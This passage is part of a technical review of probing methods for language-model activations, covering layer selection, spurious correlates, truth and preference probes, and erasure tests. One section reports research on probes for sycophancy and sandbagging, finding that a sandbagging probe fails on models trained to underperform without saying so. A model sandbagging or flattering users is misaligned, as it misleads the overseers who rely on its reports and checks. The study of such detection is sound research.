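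The second layer's gain in selectivity came entirely from worse memorisation. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on the random tags and by 0.6 on the real tags. Selectivity would also rise in a layer that had lost some word identity and gained no grammar, so the gain does not prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Accuracy and selectivity sometimes rank the layers the same way. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was both more accurate and slightly more selective (6.7 points against 6.2) on the first layer.

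Conditional probing tests the explanation more directly, because it gives the probe the word vectors at every layer. It halved the first layer's measured lead in part-of-speech information but did not reverse it. For the type of grammatical link between two words, the lead shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. Hewitt and colleagues also applied the method to RoBERTa, a model with twelve contextual layers. With ordinary probes, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the embeddings decayed, while the part that depends on context persisted into much deeper layers.

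### The best of 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers and none of them contains any information about the concept. The test set has 200 items with two equally common labels, so each probe should score 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer's accuracy would therefore average about 57%. For a layer chosen in advance, that score would pass a conventional significance test.

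Real layers are not independent, because each one modifies the activations it receives from the layer before. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess would halve and the best layer's accuracy would average about 54%. More test items would also reduce the excess. With 5,000 items, it would be only 1.5 points even if the layers were independent.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how much choosing the best layer inflates the score in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini used 45 pairs of true and false sentences and searched for a direction that separated them at each of 29 depths. The best held-out AUROC was 0.938, where 0.5 is chance. Vicidomini then randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, 200 times. The best layer's AUROC now averaged 0.588 and exceeded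 0.664 in 5% of the runs. The truth signal was therefore far stronger than the search could produce by chance, but a result of 0.65 would have been weak evidence. Shuffling labels item by item is a poor test of a probe's capacity, but it works well here because it shows how high a score the search alone can produce.

The size of the bias varies between studies. Acharya and colleagues found that choosing the layer on the test data would have raised their accuracies by only 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found an average increase of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191 in models of brain-wave recordings. In 9 of 36 comparisons between the selected layer and the output layer, choosing on the test data reversed the result.

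Searching across layers can also make chance results look statistically significant. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Méloux and colleagues tested many directions at every layer of a BERT with random weights for a correlation with sentiment in 300 film-review sentences, and several passed the usual significance threshold. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies it to a search over as many as 49 layers, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.001. The correction guards against false discoveries but does not lower an inflated accuracy, so the paper treats its best-layer scores on unfamiliar domains as optimistic upper bounds.

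### Choosing the layer inside the training data

To remove the bias, the experimenter has to choose the layer without looking at the labels used for the final score. A separate validation set is enough if there is plenty of data. With only a few hundred items, nested cross-validation makes better use of them:

1. Divide the items into, say, ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other nine folds' items into five inner folds. For each layer, train a probe on four inner folds and test it on the fifth, rotating until every inner fold has served as the test.
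3. Choose the layer with the best average score and train a new probe there on all nine outer folds.
4. Test that probe on the fold set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, then average the ten scores.

In the example without any signal, some layer will still score highest in step 2 by chance. That advantage doesn't carry over to the outer fold, so the probe's expected accuracy there is 50%. If the items come in groups, such as sentences on the same topic, each group has to stay within one fold at both levels.

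In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated gene data for 40 samples, with 6,000 random measurements each and no difference between the two classes. When they used ordinary cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings, the estimated error of the best setting averaged 37.8%, although its true error was 50%. Nested cross-validation gave 54.2%, which was slightly too pessimistic but much closer. The layer in a probing experiment is also a setting, so reporting the best layer's cross-validated accuracy can overstate how accurate the probe is.

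In nested cross-validation, the selected layer can differ from one outer fold to the next. The final score therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the layer search, rather than how well any one layer works. If the selected layers are scattered across the network, the data probably cannot identify a best layer. Mehri and Schütze used nested cross-validation to choose layers in their study of fine-tuning.

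### Why equal probes are not equally strong at every layer

Comparing layers may be unfair even if each layer's score is unbiased. A fixed penalty on large weights restricts a probe more when the activations vary less, as it did on the random copy of DINOv3, and activation size can also differ between layers of the same model.

Such differences can be very large. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Software can add to the problem. The library used for *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) returned the last set of activations after the model's final normalisation. Their average length was 273, compared with 393 one layer earlier. To produce the same scores after that shrinkage, a probe would need weights about 1.4 times as large, which would roughly double a penalty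 on squared weights.

Standardising the activations at each layer, as Acharya and colleagues did, gives every coordinate the same variance, but some layers can still vary along fewer directions than others. Li and Subramani found that very few directions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and that the variation spread out again in the last layers. With a fixed regularisation penalty, a concept can therefore seem to fade only because it now lies along a direction with little variation, so it is best to tune the penalty separately for each layer. The ELMo results are a reason to run the control task at each layer as well.

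### The embedding layer as a reference point

A probe on the embedding layer shows what can be predicted before the model has combined any words. Its score reflects only one token if it reads a single token, or the sentence's vocabulary without the word order if it reads an average over the sentence. Suppose a probe for harm scores 94% at layer 20. If a probe on the averaged embeddings scores 92%, vocabulary is enough to reach nearly the same accuracy. If it scores 55%, the layers in between have made the concept much easier for a probe to read.

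Vicidomini used the embedding layer to check the experimental design. Every sentence ended with a full stop, and the probe read the activation at that position. Since a full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, a probe on the embedding layer had to score exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and probes on the embedding layer averaged 0.534 across six models, so some of the apparent truth signal would have come from the identity of that word.

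For many properties, the embedding layer accounts for most of the score. In the spelling experiments of Acharya and colleagues, it provided 73% of the probes' gain over a simple baseline for a word's last letter and 82% for its most frequent letter, but only 53% to 56% for its first letter.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends giving each score a ceiling as well as a floor. The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The rescaled score is

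(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The embedding layer's probe accuracy could serve as the floor. With a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.70, layers that score 0.60 and 0.65 are one third and two thirds of the way from floor to ceiling. Rescaling cannot change the order of the layers, because they share a floor and ceiling, but it can show that a small gap in accuracy matters. The ceiling is harder to find than the floor, because on real data it can only be estimated from the best predictor anyone has trained.

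### One readable layer or many

A developer who freezes the model and trains only a new output head on the last layer can use only the information readable from that layer. Fine-tuning all the weights can use information from any layer, so low probe accuracy at the last layer is no reason to abandon a training target. But it does matter how many layers the concept is readable from.

If a probe can read a concept only in the first few layers, fine-tuning may have to change the later layers so that the information reaches the output in a usable form. Ordinary fine-tuning may make few of these changes near the input. Rizwan and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, testing whether a sentence's activations were closer to those of its paraphrase than to those of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The two versions performed almost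 alike up to about the middle of the network and differed mainly in the layers after it.

If a concept is readable only in the late layers, the probe may be reading the reply the model is about to give, which can change with the prompt. The model also has little computation left in which to use the concept. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that later layers have minimal effect on the model's predictions for future tokens. A concept such as harm to the user has to shape a whole answer, so it would be more useful if it were available earlier.

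Truthfulness and sentiment seem to be easier for fine-tuning to pick up. In the three models that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines, the AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of the depth upwards. Fine-tuning can therefore draw on the concept at many layers, and the choice of layer hardly affects the probe's score. But readability at every depth can have a trivial cause. When *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* used an easier set of sentences, the probes were almost perfect at all layers. A score that starts near chance at the embedding layer, rises early and stays high is more encouraging. That such concepts are easier to train is a conjecture, and testing it would require concepts with the same peak accuracy that are readable over different numbers of layers.

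## Whether the probe found the target concept or a correlate of it

A probe can be accurate because the model represents a correlate of the target concept rather than the concept itself. Suppose we probe for harmful requests, and most of the harmful requests in our data happen to be rude. A probe that detects rudeness will classify most of them correctly. It may need few labels, do much better than the same probe on an untrained network, and stay accurate across many layers, because the model represents rudeness. A control task with random labels won't reveal the problem, because it tests for memorisation, and this probe relies on a real correlation between rudeness and the labels.

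Rudeness is then a spurious feature, or correlate: it goes with the target concept in the labelled data without being the target concept.

### How a probe comes to rely on the correlate

Suppose each activation contains just two numbers. The first is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, plus noise with standard deviation σₕ = 1. The second is +1 for a rude request and −1 for a polite one, plus noise with standard deviation σᵣ = 0.1. Half the requests are harmful, half are rude, and the two properties agree in 95% of cases, so their correlation is ρ = 0.9. If we fit a linear probe for harm by least squares, then

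(weight on rudeness) / (weight on harm) = ρσₕ² / (1 − ρ² + σᵣ²) = 0.9 / 0.20 = 4.5.

This probe is 95% accurate on new requests from the same source, while a probe using the harm number alone could reach only 84%. But the first probe is almost always wrong on polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones.

The ratio of the rudeness weight to the harm weight depends on how hard harm is to read. If the harm number were as clear as the rudeness number, the ratio would be 0.045 and the probe would nearly ignore rudeness. The ratio also depends on the correlation between harm and rudeness. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.66, so harm gets the larger weight.

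Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how correlations between concepts affect probes. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, increasingly correlated. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples where they differ can be enough.

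### Balanced data and matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation from the data. An experimenter who can measure rudeness can include equal numbers of rude and polite requests in each class, which makes both ρ and the weight on rudeness zero. But balancing the classes by discarding requests can remove most of the data. If 2,000 requests have the 95% agreement of the example, only 50 are polite and harmful and 50 are rude and harmless, so balancing all four groups would leave 200 requests.

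Matched pairs help with features that are hard to measure or list. The experimenter writes a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, keeping the tone, length and topic the same. Reblitz-Richardson, who used such pairs for moral probes, also trained probes for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic, with and without matched pairs. The average cosine between the six probes' weight vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.013 when every sentence had its own neutral counterpart, but 0.53 when all six concepts shared one set of 40 neutral sentences.

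Tense and topic have little in common, so the second set of probes had probably learned partly to recognise the neutral sentences. This could not be detected from accuracy, because both sets of probes reached 100% at their best layer.

Pairing each example with a rewritten version that lacks the target concept controls only for the features the writer kept the same. If rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones also makes them less emotional, emotion still correlates with harm, and the probe may be detecting emotion instead.

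### When each label comes from its own dataset

Researchers often take each category from a different benchmark, which makes it impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a probe has detected the category or the benchmark. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem with 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

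But αNLI questions have two possible answers while the other benchmarks' questions have four, and ARC consists of science questions. A probe trained to name the benchmark necessarily also scored 100%, because its labels were the original probe's labels renamed.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

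That conclusion is too strong, because the method would have produced the fall whatever the model represented. Apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty, regressing on the benchmark subtracts each benchmark's average activation, so all three averages become zero. Consider a softmax probe whose weights are all zero and whose constants match the share *p*ₖ of each label. The gradient of its total cross-entropy with respect to the weights for label *k* is

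*p*ₖ × (sum of all activations) − (sum of the activations with label *k*) = 0.

Since the problem is convex, no other weights fit the data better, and the probe can do no better than chance. Even a model that represented the three types of reasoning perfectly would have given the same result. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed signal. They leave to future work a regression that removes only the number of options and the response length.

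Sahoo and colleagues' first result is still a good reason to distrust the probe's 100% accuracy. When they dropped αNLI, so that every question had four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. It could have been using the type of reasoning, the subject matter or the wording, and the data don't show which. The benchmarks also may not require three kinds of reasoning. By a rough measure based on similarity between activations, the model's written reasoning was closest to a description of the intended type only 42.5% of the time. A better experiment would compare different types of reasoning in an identical format, or subtypes within one benchmark, and they propose both.

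### Predicting the labels from the text alone

Another check is a raw-input baseline, a classifier that predicts the labels from surface features of the text. If it does no better than chance, those features cannot explain the probe's success, at least in the form the classifier could use. If it does well, the probe may be using the same features.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) builds a method around this comparison. The target concept is familiarity, meaning whether a language model saw particular test items in training. The surface classifier takes as input averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy, with each accuracy averaged over the two classes.

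On WikiMIA, a dataset for detecting training texts, the surface classifier was about 86% accurate without access to the model under test. The texts the model may have seen are older than the others, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. High probe accuracy on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence that the probe found familiarity. When Braun compared the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, the surface classifier scored between 49% and 52%.

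Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier's accuracy depends on how the experimenter builds it. In simulations without any familiarity signal, Braun enlarged the classifier's input from 96 numbers to 1,200. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% because it had to estimate more weights from the same few hundred items. The probe's apparent advantage grew, and the false-positive rate of a test based on the largest advantage at any layer rose from 3% to 99%.

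Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy *A*ₗ varies across layers, using weights *c*ₗ that add up to zero. The surface classifier's accuracy *S* is the same at every layer, so it cancels:

Σₗ *c*ₗ(*A*ₗ − *S*) = Σₗ *c*ₗ*A*ₗ.

However, surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To estimate this effect, Braun splits texts the model has not seen into two groups with different surface features, trains probes to tell them apart, and subtracts the resulting pattern. On WikiMIA, these probes' accuracy varied by up to 29 points between layers.

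The cleanest data came from earlier researchers, who had inserted randomly chosen test items into a model's training data, either 7 or 50 times. Because the choice was random, the inserted and withheld items differed on average only in exposure, and the surface classifier scored about 51%. One of Braun's four tests on these models gave p = 0.0075, but the estimated correction was very noisy. Allowing for that noise raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reports no evidence of familiarity in any of the four tests. Experimenters cannot randomise a concept like harm in this way, because they cannot randomly assign whether a fixed sentence is harmful, so they have to rely on matching.

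A classifier built on simple counts can also miss clues that are obvious to a reader. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). A system prompt may ask for the behaviour, or the model may mention it in its written reasoning. Filtering out the tokens containing these clues reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

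The paper also tests models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is practically chance. The special training may also have contributed to the drops, but the results suggest that the sandbagging probe was mostly detecting text about sandbagging.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

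An experimenter can also check for correlates without naming them in advance, by testing the probe on a second dataset that other people collected for other purposes. The second dataset will probably have different accidental patterns, so the probe's accuracy should fall if it relied on those in the first.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used this test on probes for language learners' proficiency level. They probed seven embedding models using 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. They tested the probes first on held-out essays from the same mixture of collections, then on whole collections left out one at a time. Their surface classifier used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

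The scores are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the true levels and penalise large errors more heavily than small ones. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Same mixture | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface classifier | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On a new collection, the probes kept less than a third of their advantage over three simple measurements. More flexible probes had the same problem. The score of the best multilayer classifier on the largest Qwen model fell from 0.740 to 0.473.

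Recognising which collection an essay comes from helps a probe in the first test, because the collections differ in level. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays are at two neighbouring levels near the bottom of the scale, while in one of the English collections, 373 of 488 are at the upper levels. A probe that recognised Italian could therefore make a good guess at an essay's level without judging the writing.

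The drop doesn't prove that the models lack a general representation of proficiency. The surface classifier also lost 0.11, although it was never given the language or topic, so some of the drop must have other causes. The collections assigned levels in different ways, including averaged ratings, pairwise rankings by native speakers and the level of the course a learner was taking. Even a probe that had found proficiency itself would not fully match labels based on a different definition of it.

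A cross-dataset test can also fail because the probe's threshold is wrong for the new text. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on plain moral statements to short stories about dilemmas. With their original thresholds, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. But the probes for all six categories scored the moral sentence in a matched pair higher than the other more than 95% of the time, so their directions had transferred. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy.

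Success on a second dataset is stronger evidence than success on the first, but some correlates are present in both. For example, harmful requests may be ruder than harmless ones in both datasets, so a probe that detects rudeness could succeed on each.

### Truth

It is hard to rule out every correlate of a concept such as truth. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested several early truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that did well on plain statements often failed on their negations, such as "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued more generally that other properties, such as being commonly believed, accompany truth in almost any set of labelled statements, so good accuracy cannot show which property the probe has found.

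Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, which used much stricter tests. They trained probes on one kind of statement, such as the locations of cities, and tested them on others, such as translations from Spanish and comparisons of numbers. Many probes transferred, and training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, which is evidence that the truth probes weren't only detecting how likely the words were.

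If a truth probe also works on new topics and negated sentences, that rules out many correlates, but the probe may still be detecting whether the model would endorse a statement rather than whether the statement is true. In a chatbot trained to be accurate, the two nearly always coincide. Vicidomini's truth probes, which used the activation at a full stop, had the same limitation.

A probe may score well on a target concept by detecting a correlate of it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict which tasks a model would choose, without using any truth labels, and found that it also separated true statements from false ones fairly well. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false statements, all on matters that both of their models had answered correctly three times out of three. The average scores for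 true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores were normally distributed, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

The overlap could mean that the model represents truth and prefers true statements, or that truth probes partly detect a general sense of approval. Gilg and colleagues cite two other findings that fit the second explanation. In 2025, Lu, Song and Wang found a single axis in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that affects the model's choices about value, sentiment and truth. In 2026, Lampinen and colleagues reported that apparent representations of factuality can change during a conversation to fit the role the model is playing.

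One way to test whether a probe tracks truth or the model's endorsement is to give the model a role in which it endorses statements it otherwise treats as false. The probe's scores on those statements should stay the same if it tracks truth and reverse if it tracks endorsement. The difference matters to a developer who wants an honest model, because a model trained towards endorsement would assert whatever suited its current role.

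### Morality

Reblitz-Richardson used matched pairs and also tested the moral probes against several rival explanations. Average probe accuracy rose from 51% on the untrained network to 97% after 5,000 training steps, so the probes depended on something the network learned during pretraining.

But on very small test sets, the accuracy was already between 94% and 100% at the first layer of the finished model. A single layer can do little to combine words into a representation of a moral situation. The probes may have relied on pretrained representations of words such as "betrayed", which carry emotional as well as moral meaning.

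To test whether the moral directions shared something specifically moral, Reblitz-Richardson compared them with the six non-moral directions that used matched twins. The average cosine was 0.26 between pairs of moral directions and 0.013 between pairs of non-moral ones. However, only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, was emotional, and there is no reason to expect sentiment to share a direction with tense or grammaticality. A fairer comparison would use several emotional but non-moral concepts, such as fear of a storm or grief over an illness. Reblitz-Richardson names such a control but did not run it, so emotional charge remains a plausible explanation for what the moral directions share.

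The last control compared the directions from the original sentences with directions from 30 short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists had written and tested. In a larger model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosines between the two sets were between 0.07 and 0.21. Random directions with that many dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the agreement is real but small. Both sets contrast moral text with neutral text, and the psychologists' set used one shared group of neutral sentences. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the generic difference between charged and neutral text that appeared with the non-moral concepts.

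If the probes found emotional charge rather than the target concept, a developer who fine-tuned on similar sentences could get a model that objects to a sad scene in a novel but helps with fraud when the request is calmly worded.

### Preference

Preference has an advantage over truth and morality as a target concept, because the labels come from the model's own choices and an experimenter can change those choices without changing the task. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the project that led to Gilg and colleagues' paper, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-27B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete. These choices were used to fit a utility score μ for each of 10,000 tasks. Under this fit, the model prefers a task with score μ₁ to one with score μ₂ in a share Φ(μ₁ − μ₂) of choices, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.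 A linear probe then predicts the score from the model's activations on the task alone.

The obvious correlate of a model's preference for a task is the type of task. If the model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, a probe can predict its preferences by recognising mathematics and harm. In the report, the probe was therefore trained on all topics but one and tested on the one left out. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.82 for the instruction-tuned model, slightly below the 0.86 for new tasks on familiar topics. It was 0.63 for the base model, which had only gone through pretraining, and 0.35 for a small sentence-embedding model.

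The 0.63 result shows that pretraining had already produced features that correlate with the instruction-tuned model's preferences across topics. It does not show that the base model had these preferences, because all three probes predicted the instruction-tuned model's choices. The report offers two explanations. The base model may represent what the character it is writing for would value, or it may have complex descriptive features that happen to match later preferences. Testing on held-out topics cannot distinguish between these explanations.

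The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 is also hard to interpret. It was largest for mathematics, coding and safety-related topics, which developers tend to emphasise after pretraining. But the probe was applied to the instruction-tuned model at the token that opens its reply and to the base model at the last token of the prompt. Later training may have changed where the model gathers information as well as what it represents.

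The more demanding controls changed the preference but kept the task the same. With instructions such as "You hate cheese", the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices on tasks about the named subject. However, a text classifier might produce a similar correlation, since the instruction states the preference outright.

Gilg and colleagues addressed this with a much stronger text baseline, a probe trained to predict the same utilities from the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared harmful and harmless versions of tasks, each with a response that carried out the request. With the ordinary assistant, the preference probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil character, the preference probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. The text-embedding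 probe scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, by 3.23 points with the ordinary assistant and 1.01 points with the evil character.

This is good evidence that the preference probe detected more than the harmfulness of the task, but it is not conclusive, because the text baseline did reverse on a different test, where the prompt told the model to lie about facts. The probes also did not transfer at all between the ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be sadistic. These experiments changed the character of instruction-tuned models, so they leave open whether a model that has only been pretrained represents preferences or only their correlates.

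### Which concept the training data specifies

Developers often choose fine-tuning examples much as experimenters choose probe examples, so a correlate in one set is likely to be in the other. If a developer freezes the model and trains only a linear output by least squares on the two-number activations above, the calculation is the same as for the probe. The output weights rudeness 4.5 times as heavily as harm, and the model looks 95% correct until someone tests it on a polite harmful request. Fine-tuning all the weights can also change the activations, so the outcome may differ. But at the start of training, the correlate is easier to read from the activations, and relying on it removes most of the error.

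Fine-tuning may teach the model a correlate instead of the target if the correlate is easier for a probe to read. It therefore makes sense to probe for suspected correlates as well as the target, using the same number of labels for each. If a probe needs only 20 examples to detect rudeness but 2,000 to detect harm, good performance on the fine-tuning data would be weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise harm.

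The developer should train the harm probe on data where harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to be rude. In the worked example, the probe's accuracy would then fall from 95% to 84%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well a probe can read harm from the model, and the drop would give the developer reason to add many more polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones before fine-tuning.

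## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even when a probe has found exactly the intended concept, the model may never use that part of its activations. To test this, experimenters remove or alter the direction the probe found while the model is running, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and compare the output with the original. If the output changes much more than it does after an equally large random change to the activations, the model was probably using something along that direction.

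### Properties that the task never needed

This is worth checking because networks can encode properties that do not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help an encoder choose between the three answers. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

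The probe scored 82.8% on a recurrent encoder trained on the past-tense pairs, and 82.9% on the same encoder trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64% but was still about the same for both training sets. They also trained encoders to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the irrelevant letter well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less information about it but did the task equally well, so a large language model may have plenty of room for properties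 it doesn't need.

### Erasing a property from BERT

These experiments show that a network can encode a property without needing it, but not whether a given model uses a given property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this directly by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measuring how well it could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

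1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions it uses. For a direction ŵ of length 1, this means replacing *h* with *h*′ = *h* − (ŵ·*h*)ŵ, which makes ŵ·*h*′ zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations, delete its directions too, and continue until a new classifier is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

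Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer when the input included the word to be predicted. Without deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after erasure | After random deletion |
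|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the model does not use. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet erasing them from BERT's last layer made word prediction very slightly better. However, only the output layer comes after the last layer, so this test could not show whether earlier layers use the boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from earlier layers, erasing them from the middle layers hurt prediction somewhat, so a concept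 that is unused at one layer can still be used at another.

They also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word prediction. This is limited evidence, because there were only six properties and raw accuracy is a poor way to compare them. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but it is only 7 points better than guessing the most common label. Ranking the properties by their gain over that guess raises the rank correlation with the loss to 0.77. But the loss also follows the number of deleted directions exactly, so we cannot tell from these figures which property matters most. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties for much the same reason.

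BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage than erasure for grammatical links and fine parts of speech. They then tried a gentler method, deleting one direction per label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. For fine parts of speech, deleting 45 such directions reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, and the gentler method gives much more convincing evidence of this than the earlier erasure did.

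### What remains after deleting one direction

Many experimenters delete only the probe's own direction, which is quicker than erasing the whole property. *Refit the Probe* shows that this usually leaves the concept readable. The study trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe fitted to the same layer came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 networks.

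The paper explains this with the example of an activation that stores a label *y* twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first number, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second number. The deletion ruins the network's answers if its next layer reads the first number, but doesn't change them if that layer reads the second.

*Refit the Probe* concludes that neither a large nor a small drop in performance after deleting a direction shows whether the network needs the concept. That is right, but a large drop does show that the network uses some information along that direction, provided that deleting random directions has no such effect. A small drop is much harder to interpret.

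Erasing many directions reversed some of the conclusions. On parity and on a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Iterative projection, which could remove up to 100 of the 128 directions, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one network, though, a new probe's accuracy on parity was 51.4% after erasure, barely above chance, and the network still solved the task.

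The study also tested two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity. Erasure reduced accuracy above chance by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random deletions. This is evidence that the models used the readable information after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether they used it before.

The effect of deleting a probe's direction also depends on the layer. When the fine-tuned Mamba tracked bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 23. Deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by only 0.7 points at that layer, but by 46 points at layer 19. An experimenter who intervenes only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could easily miss the model's use of a concept.

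### Components that feed the probe and components that feed the output

Palit and colleagues traced how a probe's score arises inside Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They approximated the models' feed-forward blocks with a large set of features, each active on few inputs. For each prompt, they identified the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the most likely next token. They then removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the token, or to both. The table shows how often, in per cent, this changed the most likely next token, with Gemma's figure before Llama's.

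| Concept | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 38 / 78 |
| Sentiment | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 25 |
| Reasoning | 0 / 0 | 92 / 100 | 17 / 58 |
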